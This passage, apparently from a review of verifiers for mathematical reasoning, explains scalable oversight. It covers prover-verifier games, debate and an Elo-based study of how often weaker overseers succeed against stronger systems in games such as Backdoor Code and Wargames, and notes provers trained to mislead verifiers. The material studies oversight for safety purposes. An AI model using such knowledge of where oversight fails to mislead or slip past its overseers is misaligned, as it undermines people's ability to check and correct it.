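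This kind of training addresses weak labels rather than verifier size. The verifier can be as large as the generator while its human supervisors understand only the easy problems. The training could therefore help people oversee a system that exceeds their own ability, without reducing the compute the verifier needs. A small verifier may also be unable to follow the steps that hard problems require, and more easy examples won't necessarily fix that.

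### Overseers weaker than the systems they judge

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) counts prover-verifier games among them, along with debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tried to measure how the chance that oversight succeeds changes with the capability gap between the two systems.

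The study treats oversight as a game and uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In an evenly balanced game, a player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is 1/11, or about 9%, for a gap of 400. Each model has a general rating for its overall ability and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in a particular game. In the fitted curves, skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play it, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered it. A small verifier could therefore do as well as a large one on a task that both have mastered, even if their general abilities are far apart.

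The overseer's estimated chances of success at a general gap of 400 points differed greatly between the four games.

| Game | Successful oversight (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 |
| Wargames | 9.4 |

Three of the figures are not much above the 9% for a game that favours neither role, so the overseer gained little from its role. In Debate, the overseer won about half the time, as it would against an equally strong opponent, so the game's structure cancelled the gap. This suggests that how oversight is arranged can matter as much as how strong the overseer is. In all four games, the overseer's chances fell further when the system it oversaw was stronger.

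These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each smaller step is safer, but every step must succeed. Three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. A chain of verifiers, each slightly larger than the last, would have the same weakness.

The figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary best-of-n mathematics, because the stronger player in these games is trying to win, while an ordinary generator isn't trying to hide its mistakes. They are more relevant to generators trained against a verifier, as the misleading prover was. None of the four games involves checking proofs, and an Elo gap is not a size ratio, so a developer can't use the fitted laws to work out how many parameters a mathematical verifier needs.
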